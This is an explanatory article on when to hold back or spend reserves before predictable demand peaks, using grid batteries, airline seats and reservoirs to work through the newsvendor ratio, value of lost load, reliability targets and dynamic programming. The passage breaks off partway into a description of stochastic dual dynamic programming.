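# Reserving or spending a safety margin before a known peak in demand: how AI agents decide, fail and can be tested

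## What does it mean to reserve or spend a safety margin before a known peak?

A safety margin is the amount by which the available resource exceeds the demand expected at a given time. A reserve is the part of a resource that someone deliberately keeps unused to meet later or unexpected demand. The margin can shrink while the reserve stays the same, for example when the forecast for tomorrow's demand rises overnight.

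A known peak is a period of high demand whose timing people can foresee, though its size is usually uncertain. Electricity grids have one on hot summer evenings, and shops have one before Christmas, when they must pay for stock they have not yet sold. Before the peak, whoever manages the resource, whether a person or a program, must repeatedly choose between using a unit now and holding it for later. Both options have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use given up. Using the unit now gives up its best later use, which may be only a few hours away. Holding it gives up the sale or work it would have supported today.

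In pricing and inventory management, the protection level is the quantity kept back for later, more valuable demand. It needs a release rule that specifies under what condition someone may use the reserve, and who or what decides whether that condition is met.

### What is known about the peak, and what is not

Electricity offers well-documented cases. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes a supply outlook before each summer. CAISO's *2026 Summer Loads and Resources Assessment* (2026) forecast that the year's demand would peak on 2 September, between 5 and 6 pm. The central forecast was 46,844 megawatts (MW, a rate of supply), with even odds that the actual peak would be higher. There was a one-in-twenty chance that it would exceed 52,122 MW, about 11 percent more. The central forecast also left out new buildings and factories that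 were waiting for a connection, because their timing was unclear. These could have added roughly 1,569 MW.

A planner who knows when a peak will come still knows very little about it. Its duration is uncertain too, and a battery that would comfortably cover three hours of high demand may be empty in the fifth. Supply can also fail during the peak. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, judged in its 2026 summer assessment that every area had enough supply for a normal peak. As quoted in a Senate Energy Committee document, NERC still found elevated risk in some areas under harsher scenarios, which included extreme demand, historically high outage rates and low wind or solar output.

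CAISO simulates these unknowns. It ran 500 versions of the year, each with its own hourly demand, sun, wind and plant breakdowns, and counted the days on which resources fell short of demand plus most of the required reserves. Its target was one such day in ten years, and it found 2,547 MW more than the target required. The simulated breakdowns are independent of demand and weather, which is a questionable assumption because heat can raise demand and hamper power plants at the same time. CAISO warns that its assessment does not account for extreme events that coincide, such as drought, wildfire and a heatwave across the whole region.

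An older and simpler yardstick is the planning reserve margin, which NERC defines as

(resources − peak demand) / peak demand,

where the demand figure is normally the even-odds forecast, less any demand that operators can switch off. With 115 MW of resources and a 100 MW peak, the margin is 15 percent. NERC has assigned that figure to regions that rely mainly on thermal plants and have set no target of their own.

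### Storable resources and perishable capacity

The planning reserve margin measures capacity, so NERC cautions that it is misleading for systems short of energy, such as dams with little water behind them. A dam with 100 MW of turbines counts as 100 MW in the ratio whether its lake is full or nearly dry. The ratio is also misleading for a battery if it ignores the state of charge, the energy stored in the battery at a given moment.

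Water, battery energy and cash can be stored, so a unit saved at 3 pm is still available at 6 pm, minus some leakage. The agent can therefore weigh the two uses directly. But storage capacity is limited, so a battery that stays full through a sunny midday has no room for cheap solar power.

Perishable capacity, such as a server-hour, is lost if it isn't used at the time. If a computing cluster expects a rush at 6 pm, turning away a six-hour job at 2 pm helps because the job would have held its machine until 8, but turning away a one-hour job saves nothing for the rush because the machine would have been free again by 3. The agent therefore has to consider how long each job will last and whether it can interrupt the work. Leaving a machine idle at 2 pm is wasteful unless the only jobs available would run into the peak.

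Many real assets are partly storable and partly perishable. The energy in a battery is storable, but its rate of delivery is perishable. A 25 MW battery cannot deliver 100 MWh in a single hour, however much energy its owner has saved. Generating capacity is also perishable, and repairs are among the commitments that can make it unavailable. A plant that its owner takes apart for repairs in late August may still be out of service on 2 September.

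### Two errors with different costs

An agent that runs short incurs a shortage cost, the loss from each unit of demand it cannot meet, while holding too much means forgoing sales, work or savings. These losses are rarely equal, because they involve different harms and often affect different people. On a grid, unmet demand can stop lifts and leave homes without cooling, while a surplus megawatt-hour usually means a missed sale. Holding too much can also be the larger loss. If a batch of overnight calculations finishes at nine instead of seven, the harm may be slight, but an idle rack of expensive processors costs money the whole time.

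Energy-Storage.news' *California electric system operator CAISO prepares to ‘embrace historic tide’* reported that battery owners had complained about a requirement to keep charge for critical periods because it shut some facilities out of real-time market opportunities. The owners saw the requirement as a leftover from rules written for conventional power plants.

Whether an agent held too much or too little should be judged against the best decision it could have made with what it knew beforehand, not by the outcome alone. Energy left over after a mild evening does not prove that the agent held too much, just as a house that never burns down does not prove that insuring it was a mistake. People tend to investigate shortages, but an agent can keep holding too much for years without anyone noticing.

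### Grid basics

Net load is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. Gas plants, dams, batteries and other sources must supply the remainder. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *AEO2026 Fact Sheet*, total demand usually peaks in mid-afternoon, while net load peaks in the evening, after sunset. People are still cooking and cooling their homes then, but solar panels have stopped producing power. In California, even total demand on the grid peaks late, because rooftop panels directly supply part of the electricity used in the afternoon.

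California's net load falls at midday and then climbs steeply, a pattern called the duck curve. EIA's *As solar capacity grows, duck curves are getting deeper in California* (2023) explains that the climb forces conventional plants to raise output fast, and that it also creates an opportunity for batteries that charge on midday solar power and discharge in the evening. Battery capacity on the Californian system grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW in December 2024, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), and CAISO's *Key statistics* (2026) put it at 17,125 MW in early August 2026. In Texas, EIA reports, batteries supplied an average of 4,000 MW in the 8 pm hour during the summer of 2025. A growing share of the evening's supply therefore depends on what battery operators did with their charge in the afternoon.

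Operating reserve is generating, storage or demand-reduction capacity that a grid operator keeps ready to correct imbalances. It comes in several grades:

- Regulation reserve follows automatic signals every few seconds.
- Spinning reserve comes from units that are already running in step with the grid and can raise output within minutes.
- Non-spinning reserve comes from units that are off but can start quickly, typically within ten minutes.
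- Load-following reserve covers swings in demand within the hour.

CAISO's summer simulations set spinning reserve at 1.2 percent of demand and non-spinning reserve at 4.8 percent, about 2,800 MW in total at the forecast peak. In these simulations, a shortfall normally reduces load-following reserve first, then non-spinning, spinning and regulation reserve, in that order. Customers lose power only after that.

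When reserves run seriously low, North American operators declare an energy emergency at one of three levels. At level 1, all available supply is in use or committed, and the operator doubts that it can keep the required reserves. At level 2, the operator can no longer meet expected needs by ordinary means and uses measures such as public appeals and paid cuts in demand. Texas reached this level on the evening of 6 September 2023. At level 3, the operator is cutting off customers or is about to.

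### A battery at three in the afternoon

A small example puts numbers on the choice:

- A battery holds 100 MWh. It is full at 3 pm and cannot recharge before 7 pm.
- Energy sells for $80 per MWh now.
- The need at the peak follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 60 MWh and a standard deviation of 15 MWh.
- Each MWh of need that the battery cannot serve costs $5,000.
- Energy left over after the peak is worth nothing.

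The agent chooses how much energy to sell at 3 pm and keeps the rest as its reserve. Energy delivered at the peak is worth the $5,000 it saves and earns no separate payment. The example ignores conversion losses and any limit on how fast the battery can discharge.

The need will fall between 45 and 75 MWh on about two days in three. Suppose the agent holds the average, 60 MWh, and sells the other 40 for $3,200. If the need is 75, the agent is 15 MWh short and must pay $75,000. If the need is 45, it has 15 MWh left over, which would have brought $1,200 in the afternoon. The shortfall costs more than 60 times as much as a surplus of the same size, and how much to hold depends on weighing those costs against the odds. Even if the agent holds all 100 MWh, it will fall short on roughly one day in 260.

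If the same afternoon came every day, an owner who always finished with 20 MWh unused would forgo $584,000 a year. Nearly six shortages of 20 MWh would cost the same.

### Three kinds of agent

A mathematical optimiser could run this battery. Someone specifies the objective (dollars), the constraints (100 MWh, no recharging) and the probabilities, and an algorithm computes the best plan. CAISO uses mixed-integer programming to find the least-cost way of meeting demand and reserve requirements together. "Mixed-integer" means that some of the choices are whole numbers, such as 1 if a plant is on and 0 if it is off. Much depends on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the calculation extends. If the horizon ends at 5 pm, the calculation leaves out a 6 pm peak.

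A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trying actions over many simulated afternoons. It receives a numerical reward after each step and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Designers usually include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for each step it lies in the future. They have to choose the reward and build the simulator, but they don't have to specify the best plan.

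In a language-model agent, a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) repeatedly chooses actions to take through tools. An agent managing the battery might read the owner's instructions, look up the price and the forecast, place a sale through a trading tool, read the confirmation and decide again. Its objective may be only a sentence such as "maximise revenue but keep enough for tonight", which doesn't specify how much is enough.

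Engineers combine these types. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, have described language-model agents that check their work by calling conventional power-flow solvers. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* recounts this from a 2026 engineering conference.

### What AI does in utilities in late 2026

Most of the AI that utilities describe in public makes forecasts or gives advice. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use Google's tools to forecast weather, demand and finances (DiGangi, 2026, *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026)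 reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for more tools of that sort. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built a language-model assistant for grid alarms that now suggests basic actions. EPRI (2026) also presented a planning assistant that drafts a scope of work, waits for an engineer to approve it, and then has several agents run the simulations.

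The deployment closest to managing margins is a California tool for reviewing maintenance outages. Each approved outage temporarily removes capacity, so approving one is a small decision about the margin. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) described a pilot in which a language-model tool would check maintenance requests and suggest next steps, while operators made the final decision. By 2026 the tool was in production. Khuhro, an executive at the company that sells it, reports that its agents go through more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night and that staff now have a live view of the capacity margin in each area. These figures measure speed and don't show how often the tool misses an outage that matters.

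Autonomous action is much rarer. *Market Insight*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix, finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulation and operational risk. Record-keeping is another obstacle, since most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why, according to an expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026). These concerns apply to newer, learned systems. Conventional optimisation software has for many years calculated the cheapest dispatch every few minutes and sent the instructions to power plants, so using a machine to commit resources before the evening peak is not new.

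Outsiders cannot easily tell how far utilities have gone beyond using AI for advice. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it named "functional brittleness" as one of the risks.

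## How much should be held back when the size of the peak is uncertain?

The battery owner, who must decide at 3 pm how much of 100 MWh to keep for the evening, faces what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Papers left at night are worthless, and every customer who comes after the papers have sold out is a lost sale.

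### The critical ratio

Let Q be the quantity the agent holds and F(Q) the probability that it will need Q or less. The overage cost, c_o, is the loss on each unit the agent holds but doesn't need. The underage cost, c_u, is the loss on each unit it needs but doesn't hold.

Suppose the agent already holds Q units and considers one more. With probability F(Q) the extra unit goes unneeded and the agent loses c_o. With probability 1 − F(Q) the unit meets a real need and saves c_u. So the extra unit is worth holding as long as

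c_u × (1 − F(Q)) > c_o × F(Q).

As Q grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The agent should stop where they meet, which is where

F(Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

*Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a university course text, calls the fraction on the right the critical ratio. The agent should hold back enough that its probability of covering the whole need equals this ratio.

For the battery, c_o is $80, the price of the afternoon sale the owner gave up. The underage cost is the $5,000 shortage cost minus that $80, or $4,920. The critical ratio is 4,920/5,000, or 0.984, so the owner should accept a 1.6 percent chance of falling short. On a bell curve, that point is 2.14 standard deviations above the mean. The owner should therefore hold back 60 + 2.14 × 15, or about 92 MWh, and sell only 8 MWh, even though the expected need is 60 MWh.

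| Energy held (MWh) | Chance of falling short | Expected shortage cost | Afternoon sales | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | $29,900 | $3,200 | −$26,700 |
| 80 | 9% | $3,180 | $1,600 | −$1,580 |
| 92 | 1.6% | $440 | $640 | +$200 |
| 100 | 0.4% | $90 | $0 | −$90 |

For an owner, holding everything is about $290 a day worse than the best choice, and holding the average need is almost $27,000 a day worse.

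How much to hold back depends on the costs. With a shortage cost of $1,000, the acceptable chance of falling short rises to 8 percent and the reserve drops to about 81 MWh. If the owner can sell leftovers after the peak for $30, each unneeded unit costs $50 and the reserve rises to about 95 MWh.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, derived a more general version: add stock until the cost of buying and storing one more unit equals the expected value of having it. They intended it for more than warehouse stock, and mentioned reserves of manpower and stand-by devices. Their penalty for running out can include a fixed sum for any shortage as well as an amount for each missing unit. If the battery owner also owed $20,000 for any shortfall, the best reserve would again be about 95 MWh.

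### Littlewood's rule

Airlines met the problem in the early 1970s, when some began to sell discounted seats to people who booked early. An airline that sold too many of them would have to turn away late passengers willing to pay full fare, and one that sold too few would fly with empty seats. Littlewood, in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005), proposed maximising the revenue from a flight instead of the number of passengers. His rule was to keep accepting discount bookings while their value exceeds the expected revenue from the full-fare bookings they might displace. The protection level is therefore the Q at which

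value now = value later × probability that the need exceeds Q.

For the battery, this gives 80 = 5,000 × 0.016, the same answer as before. McGill and van Ryzin, in *Revenue Management* (1999), point out that the two-fare problem is essentially the newsvendor problem in another setting.

Littlewood's form shows when an agent should hold less than the expected need. Suppose full-fare demand averages 40 seats with a standard deviation of 12, and a full fare costs $400. If the discount fare is $100, the airline should protect 48 seats. If the discount fare is $300, it should protect only 32, because any further seat would have less than a 75% chance of selling at full fare, making its expected revenue less than $300.

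McGill and van Ryzin list the rule's assumptions, which include that low-value demand arrives before high-value demand, that the two are statistically independent, and that requests come one at a time. The battery satisfies the first, since the afternoon comes before the evening. Independence is doubtful, because a hot afternoon can raise both the price at 3 pm and the need at 6 pm. An owner who sees an unusually good price should check whether the same heat has raised the evening forecast before selling. The rule also treats the choice as final, whereas a real agent can revise its reserve as the peak approaches.

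### When the forecast has the wrong shape

Everything so far has used a bell curve. McGill and van Ryzin report that it fits total airline demand well but becomes less suitable as forecasters divide demand into smaller groups. A model can also badly underestimate the spread of demand. The Poisson process, a standard model of random arrivals, gives a booking class with a mean of 100 passengers a standard deviation of 10, but in practice airlines see standard deviations from 25 percent to more than 100 percent of the mean.

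A distribution with fatter tails produces extreme values more often, and whether this raises or lowers the best reserve depends on the cost of a shortage. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has fatter tails than the bell curve. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, it gives a best reserve of 93 MWh at a shortage cost of $5,000, almost unchanged from the bell curve's. At $1,000 the best reserve falls from 81 to 76 MWh, because a curve with the same standard deviation and more extremes must also have more evenings close to the average. At $35,000 it rises from about 103 to about 126 MWh. Even where the two reserves agree, the expected shortfall is more than three times as large with fat tails, because when the reserve falls short, it falls short by more.

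A more practical danger is that the forecaster fits the curve only to ordinary evenings. Suppose a heatwave raises the average need from 60 to 90 MWh on one evening in twenty. The overall average rises only to 61.5 MWh, but the owner should now hold the entire 100 MWh.

Past records can understate peak demand. Airlines' booking data leave out customers who tried to book after a fare class had closed, so McGill and van Ryzin describe methods for estimating the missing demand. An agent that estimates the size of the peak from what it supplied will also underestimate it, most severely on the days when it ran short.

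### The value of lost load

The $5,000 was an assumed figure for what electricity planners call the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) they wanted and did not get. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the US economics consultancy Brattle, estimated this value for most of Texas from about 3,000 household and 1,700 business survey responses. The survey offered households protection against an outage at a price, and asked businesses what an outage would cost them. The average for a one-hour outage without warning on a weekday afternoon was $35,685 per MWh, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. The Texas utility commission adopted the figure on 29 August 2024, according to Utility Dive.

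That average combines figures of $3,964 for households, $22,721 for medium and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. The small-business figure is so high because these businesses use little electricity, so even a moderate loss per outage becomes a huge number when Brattle divides it by megawatt-hours. The average also depends on who would lose power. Texas grid companies rarely cut off the large customers connected directly to high-voltage lines, and excluding those customers raises the average to $61,394.

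The cost per MWh also depends on how long the outage lasts. The estimate for a four-hour outage is $13,340 per MWh, well under half the one-hour figure. Losing one megawatt of supply costs about $36,000 in the first hour and only another $7,000 in the second. Most of the damage comes from the interruption itself, so the cost resembles the fixed penalty in Arrow and colleagues' model more than the constant $5,000 per MWh in the battery example.

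Estimates also differ because researchers use different methods. They can ask people what they would pay, observe what they spend on backup power, divide economic output by electricity use, or collect the costs of real outages. Each method has its own bias. For example, people may not do what they say they would, and a household's willingness to pay partly reflects its income. Advance warning lowers the cost of an outage for every type of customer, so the Texas figure probably overstates the damage from a shortage at a known peak if customers hear of it in time.

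*The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences* (2024), a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, proposes avoiding part of the problem by letting consumers opt out of paying for all or part of the shared capacity. They could then act on their own estimate of what an outage would cost them instead of a planner's average.

Based on the household figure, the battery owner would hold back about 91 MWh. Based on the Texas-wide figure, the owner would need to hold back about 103 MWh, which is more than the battery can store, and so would sell nothing at 3 pm.

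### Reliability targets and the prices they imply

Most North American planners instead aim for a fixed level of reliability, usually a loss of load on no more than one day in ten years. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, traced this standard to articles from the 1940s. The only justification they found was that it roughly matched what customers were used to.

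Planners disagree about what the "one day in ten years" reliability standard means. Some read it as one event in ten years, and others as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. On a simulated 40,000 MW system, Carden and colleagues found that the first reading required a reserve margin of 14.5 percent and the second 10 percent, a difference of 1,800 MW of power plants. For the average customer, the difference is about six minutes of outage a year, compared with around 150 minutes from faults on local lines. Both readings were still in use in 2026, when the Attorney General of Washington cited them side by side in a legal filing.

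A target like this implies a shortage cost, and one can work it out. An extra megawatt of capacity costs a certain amount each year, known as the cost of new entry, and prevents one megawatt-hour of lost load in every hour of shortage. Building is worthwhile until

hours of shortage per year = cost of new entry / value of lost load.

This is Littlewood's rule applied to power plants. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), a report by an association of grid engineers, explains that European Union countries set their standards with this formula. Their limits range from 1 to 15 hours a year because both costs differ by country.

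For Texas, ERCOT (2023) put the cost of a new gas turbine at $119,000 per megawatt-year, once one corrects an obvious slip in the printed units. Brattle's value of lost load then gives a target of 3.3 hours a year. Run backwards, the formula shows what the one-day-in-ten-years standard assumes:

- At 2.4 hours a year, the implied value of lost load is about $50,000 per MWh, inside Brattle's confidence interval.
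- At one event in ten years, which meant about 0.3 hours a year on the system that Carden and colleagues simulated, it is about $400,000, eleven times Brattle's estimate.

The second result agrees with *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2010), which argued that the standard was perhaps ten times stricter than its benefits could justify. It suggested that such caution makes more sense for planners and regulators, who have to answer for any blackout, than for the customers who pay for the spare plants.

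The formula leaves out some benefits of a larger margin. Carden and colleagues argue that spare capacity also saves customers from buying emergency power at extreme prices and insures against very expensive years. Counting those benefits would lower the implied figures. In a separate simulation of the Texas market, Brattle still found that the cheapest margin was below the traditional standard, although a higher margin would reduce risk at slightly greater cost.

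Another weakness of targets that count hours or events is that they ignore how large each shortage is. ESIG describes simulations of the British grid in which the expected amount of unserved energy stays constant while wind capacity grows. Shortages become rarer but longer and deeper.

If the battery owner faced the same afternoon every day and adopted the one-event-in-ten-years standard, the implied shortage cost would be $292,000 per MWh. The owner would have to reserve about 112 MWh, which is more than the battery can hold.

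### Why a cautious agent may hold more

The calculations so far assume a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average result. McGill and van Ryzin defend this assumption for airlines, which make millions of booking decisions a year, so good and bad luck even out. It is harder to defend for an owner who faces one large peak a year and could go bankrupt during it.

Economists study such caution as precautionary saving, the extra amount people save because their future income is uncertain. Someone dividing money between today and tomorrow saves until an extra dollar is worth the same in both periods. Uncertainty changes the split only if it changes the expected value of an extra dollar tomorrow. It raises that value if an extra dollar's value climbs faster and faster as people get poorer, because a bad outcome then raises the average more than a good one lowers it. This condition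 means that the third derivative of the utility function is positive.

Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named the strength of this response prudence. Risk aversion is how much a person dislikes uncertainty, and prudence is how strongly they prepare for it. If v is the utility of future spending, the two measures are

risk aversion = −v″/v′ and prudence = −v‴/v″.

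A person can dislike risk without being prudent, that is, without saving more because of it. Suppose someone has $200 to divide between two periods, and a coin flip will add or subtract $30 in the second. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, they save $104, compared with $100 without the risk. With quadratic utility they also dislike the risk, but still save exactly $100. Kimball also showed that a small risk affects saving about as much as a guaranteed loss equal to half the risk's variance multiplied by the person's prudence.

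Risk aversion alone justifies a larger reserve, but only when holding the reserve is the safer option. It is safer for the battery owner. A shortage makes the owner poorer, so each dollar matters more that evening. If it matters twice as much, the effective shortage cost is $10,000 and the reserve rises from 92 to 96 MWh. For the airline, accepting today's discount booking is safer than waiting for a full fare, so a risk-averse airline would protect fewer seats than Littlewood's rule gives.

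### Can anyone price a shortage?

Choosing a safe probability of running short implies a cost for shortages, even when the agent uses that rule because nobody can say what it is worth to keep a ventilator running. Arrow and colleagues made this point in 1951 in response to some earlier writers who had set stocks by choosing a probability in advance. They wrote that any such choice depends on "implicit evaluations of the damage". If demand follows a bell curve, holding two standard deviations above average demand is right when a missing unit costs about 44 times as much as stocking one. Holding three is right when it costs about 740 times as much. A manager who moves from two to three is therefore treating shortages as about seventeen times as expensive as before, whether or not they mean to.

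Arrow and colleagues accepted that such costs are often rough guesses outside business. They recommended calculating the probability of running short that a guess implies and checking whether it seems sensible. If the owner won't guess, the agent has to choose the cost itself. Even a rough guess is useful, because a large change in the cost may change the reserve only slightly. For the battery, raising the shortage cost fivefold, from $1,000 to $5,000, adds only 11 MWh.

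The objection is strongest where an average doesn't show who is harmed. Some of Brattle's respondents said that losing power would endanger lives, and Brattle could not verify how common such customers were. It also warned planners against directly using its estimates for outages of a day or longer. A household may be willing to pay little to avoid an outage because it has little money. For harms like these, an owner can set aside energy that the agent is not allowed to sell and apply the critical ratio only to the rest.

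## When should held-back resources be released?

So far the battery owner has made a single decision at 3 pm. An agent that runs a dam or a budget makes a long series of decisions, and between them the stock may grow, the forecast may change and a better use may turn up. Littlewood's comparison of a sale now with the expected value of a later one still applies at each step, but the later value is harder to calculate because it depends on every decision the agent has yet to make.

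### The value of a unit in store

The standard tool is the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. Let S be the stock at the start of period t, u the amount the agent uses, q the inflow that then arrives, and b_t(u) the benefit of using u. Let V_t(S) be the expected value of everything from period t onwards if the agent decides as well as possible. Then

V_t(S) = the maximum over u of [ b_t(u) + δ × E( V_{t+1}(S − u + q) ) ].

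E is the average over possible inflows, and δ is the discount factor, which can be 1 for a single afternoon. The stock must stay between zero and the storage capacity. Each unit used at the peak brings a much larger benefit because it avoids the shortage cost.

The equation defines each V in terms of the next, so the calculation has to start at the end. Any stock left after the peak has a known value, perhaps zero. The agent works out the last decision first, for every amount it might then hold, and uses the results to work out the decision before it, and so on back to the present. This method, called backward induction, produces a policy that gives an action for each time and level of stock, so the agent doesn't have to commit to a fixed schedule.

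Using one more unit now yields a benefit of b_t′(u) but gives up the value of keeping it, δ × E(V′_{t+1}). The agent should use a unit now only if the benefit exceeds the value of keeping it. It may therefore release some of its reserve because a better use has appeared today, or because a lower forecast for the peak has made the stored units less valuable.

Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali*, define the water value in hydropower as the fall in expected future operating cost from one more unit of stored water. For the Manantali reservoir in the Senegal River basin, they calculated an average of $79.25 per MWh, and a separate open-source model gave $81.66. The water itself is free, and its value comes from the fuel it can save and the shortages it can prevent later.

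Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, worked out the rule in 1940. France was at war and short of coal, and the managers of its electricity network had to decide each month whether to run water through the turbines or burn coal and save the water. According to *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, by the historian Klein (2007), Massé measured the value of water by the coal it saved. The hardest choice came at the end of summer. Autumn was wet in about three years out of four, and a reservoir that was already full would have no room for the rain. In a dry autumn, the saved water could prevent a shortage. If saved water is worth nothing in a wet autumn, saving it pays only when a unit in a dry autumn is worth more than four times as much as a unit now.

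Massé published the method in *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique* (1944). Aam (2016) notes in *Opprinnelsen til vannverdiberegningen*, a Norwegian history of water values, that it contained an equation equivalent to Bellman's, but without the name "dynamic programming". Swedish power companies have used such calculations since the late 1950s. Norwegian planners commonly compute a water value for every week of the year at 51 reservoir levels, from empty to full in steps of 2 percent. The value equals the cost of cutting customers off when the reservoir is empty, and is zero when it is full because any more water would spill.

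The calculation also needs water values for the end of the planning horizon, which nobody knows in advance. Planners start with a guess, calculate backwards through the final year, copy the values from the start of that year to its end, and repeat until the values stop changing. If they set the end values to zero, leftover water would count as worthless and the resulting plan would drain the reservoir.

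### A second decision at 5 pm

Suppose the battery owner can now decide twice, at 3 pm and 5 pm. At 5 pm a new forecast changes the mean need at the peak to either 50 or 70 MWh, with equal chance, and the standard deviation is 11 MWh in both cases. At 3 pm, before that forecast, the need has a mean of 60 MWh and a standard deviation of just under 15 MWh, so the overall uncertainty is about the same as before. Energy sells for $80 at 3 pm and $60 at 5 pm. The shortage cost is still $5,000, and leftover energy is still worthless after the peak.

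Backward induction starts with the decision at 5 pm. The owner should sell until the chance of needing the next unit rises to 60/5,000, or 1.2 percent. At that point the remaining reserve is 2.26 standard deviations above the mean, which is 74.8 MWh after the lower forecast and 94.8 MWh after the higher one. An owner who already has less than this should sell nothing.

These answers give the value of a stored unit at 3 pm. After either forecast, an extra unit is worth at least $60, because the owner can sell it for that much. If the owner would rather keep it for the peak, it is worth $5,000 times the chance of needing it.

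| Energy held at 3 pm (MWh) | Value of one more unit if the forecast falls | Value if it rises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $60 | $1,624 | $842 |
| 80 | $60 | $908 | $484 |
| 85 | $60 | $432 | $246 |
| 90 | $60 | $173 | $116 |
| 92.6 | $60 | $100 | $80 |
| 95 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The average falls to the 3 pm price at 92.6 MWh, so the owner should hold that much and sell 7.4 MWh. If the lower forecast arrives, the owner should sell another 17.8 MWh. If the higher forecast arrives, the owner should keep all 92.6 MWh and would want 2 MWh more, but the battery cannot recharge before the peak.

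An owner who faced the same two possibilities but had to decide once, at 3 pm, would hold only 90.4 MWh. (The earlier answer was 92 because a single bell curve has more extreme values than this mixture of two.) The chance to revise raises the initial reserve because it lowers the cost of holding too much while leaving the cost of a shortage unchanged. An unneeded unit costs the owner the full $80 if there is only one decision, but an owner who can revise recovers $60 whenever the forecast falls and loses only $20.

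The second decision raises the expected result from about $430 a day to about $810. Nearly all of the gain comes from sales at 5 pm. An owner who began with 90.4 MWh and then sold down correctly would be only about $30 a day worse off than one who began with 92.6 MWh. In this example, an owner who sets the reserve carefully at 3 pm but never revisits it gives up far more than one who starts slightly too low. The chance of falling short is 1.6 percent either way.

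The result depends on what the agent can do later. If energy sold for $80 or more at 5 pm, the agent would have no reason to sell any at 3 pm. If the battery could recharge at 5 pm for $90 per MWh, the effect would reverse and the best initial reserve would drop to about 74 MWh, because buying extra energy after a bad forecast would be cheaper than holding it every day.

### Small shortages early, to avoid a large one

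The battery owner gives up a sale to build a reserve, but a city's water manager may have to cut deliveries that people need. The simplest policy is to deliver everything customers want for as long as there is water, and store only what is left over. Under a hedging rule, the manager cuts deliveries while there is still enough for everyone and saves that water for a possible drought.

Whether a city should accept a small water shortage now to reduce a possible larger one later depends on how damage grows with the size of a shortage. Suppose the city can meet all of this season's demand but has an even chance of being 10 units short next season. Every unit it saves now reduces that shortage by one. If each missing unit always does the same damage, saving isn't worthwhile, because the city suffers a certain loss now to avoid an equal loss that may never come. Now suppose the damage is $100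 times the square of the shortage. Without saving, the expected damage is half of $10,000, or $5,000. If the city accepts a shortage of 3⅓ units now, it suffers $1,111 of damage this season and an expected $2,222 next season, for a total of $3,333. The early cut is worthwhile because people give up their least valuable uses first, such as watering lawns.

Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, derived the general condition, which is the same as Massé's. The last unit delivered should be worth as much as the last unit stored. In one of their illustrations, the benefit of delivering D units is 1,000D − 60D² and the benefit of storing S units is 800S − 30S². Setting the two marginal benefits equal gives

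D = 1.11 + A/3,

where A is all the water available. Customers in the example can use at most 8 units. With exactly 8 available, the simple policy would deliver all of them, but the best choice is to deliver 3.8 and store 4.2. The cut is so deep because stored water in this example is almost as valuable as water delivered today. When less than 1.7 units are available, hedging stops and the manager should deliver everything, since even the first stored unit would be worth less than the uses it displaced.

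Draper and Lund also note that hedging helps only if damage rises more than proportionally with the size of the shortage and dry periods persist. If a severe drought always lasted one season and heavy rain then filled the reservoir, the saved water would just spill. They cite Klemeš, who found that the best policy moves back towards the simple one as uncertainty about rainfall or economic conditions grows. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak argument for early cuts.

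If damage rises less than proportionally with the size of the shortage, the best rule reverses, and the manager should avoid shortages for as long as possible and let them be large when they come. This partly applies to blackouts, since the first hour does most of the damage in Brattle's estimates. Several short blackouts before a peak could easily hurt the same customers more than one longer blackout during it. Voluntary cuts are different because a grid operator that pays customers to reduce demand can begin with a factory that can stop cheaply, and each further cut costs more. Making such cuts early can work like a water manager's hedging, as long as they leave more energy stored for the evening.

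### Many reservoirs at once

Backward induction becomes unmanageable when an agent has several stocks, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. One reservoir with 51 possible levels gives 51 cases for each week, two such reservoirs give 2,601, and six give more than 17 billion. In each case, the agent must find the best decision for every possible inflow. Norwegian planners often avoid this problem by merging several reservoirs into one imaginary reservoir, but this gives them only one water value for the whole group.

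Stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP) keeps the reservoirs separate. Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto proposed it in 1991 because Brazil, whose power system depended heavily on hydropower, needed something faster than the existing methods. Füllner and Rebennack (2025), in *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants*, describe it as a combination of sampling and approximation. In outline, it repeats three steps:

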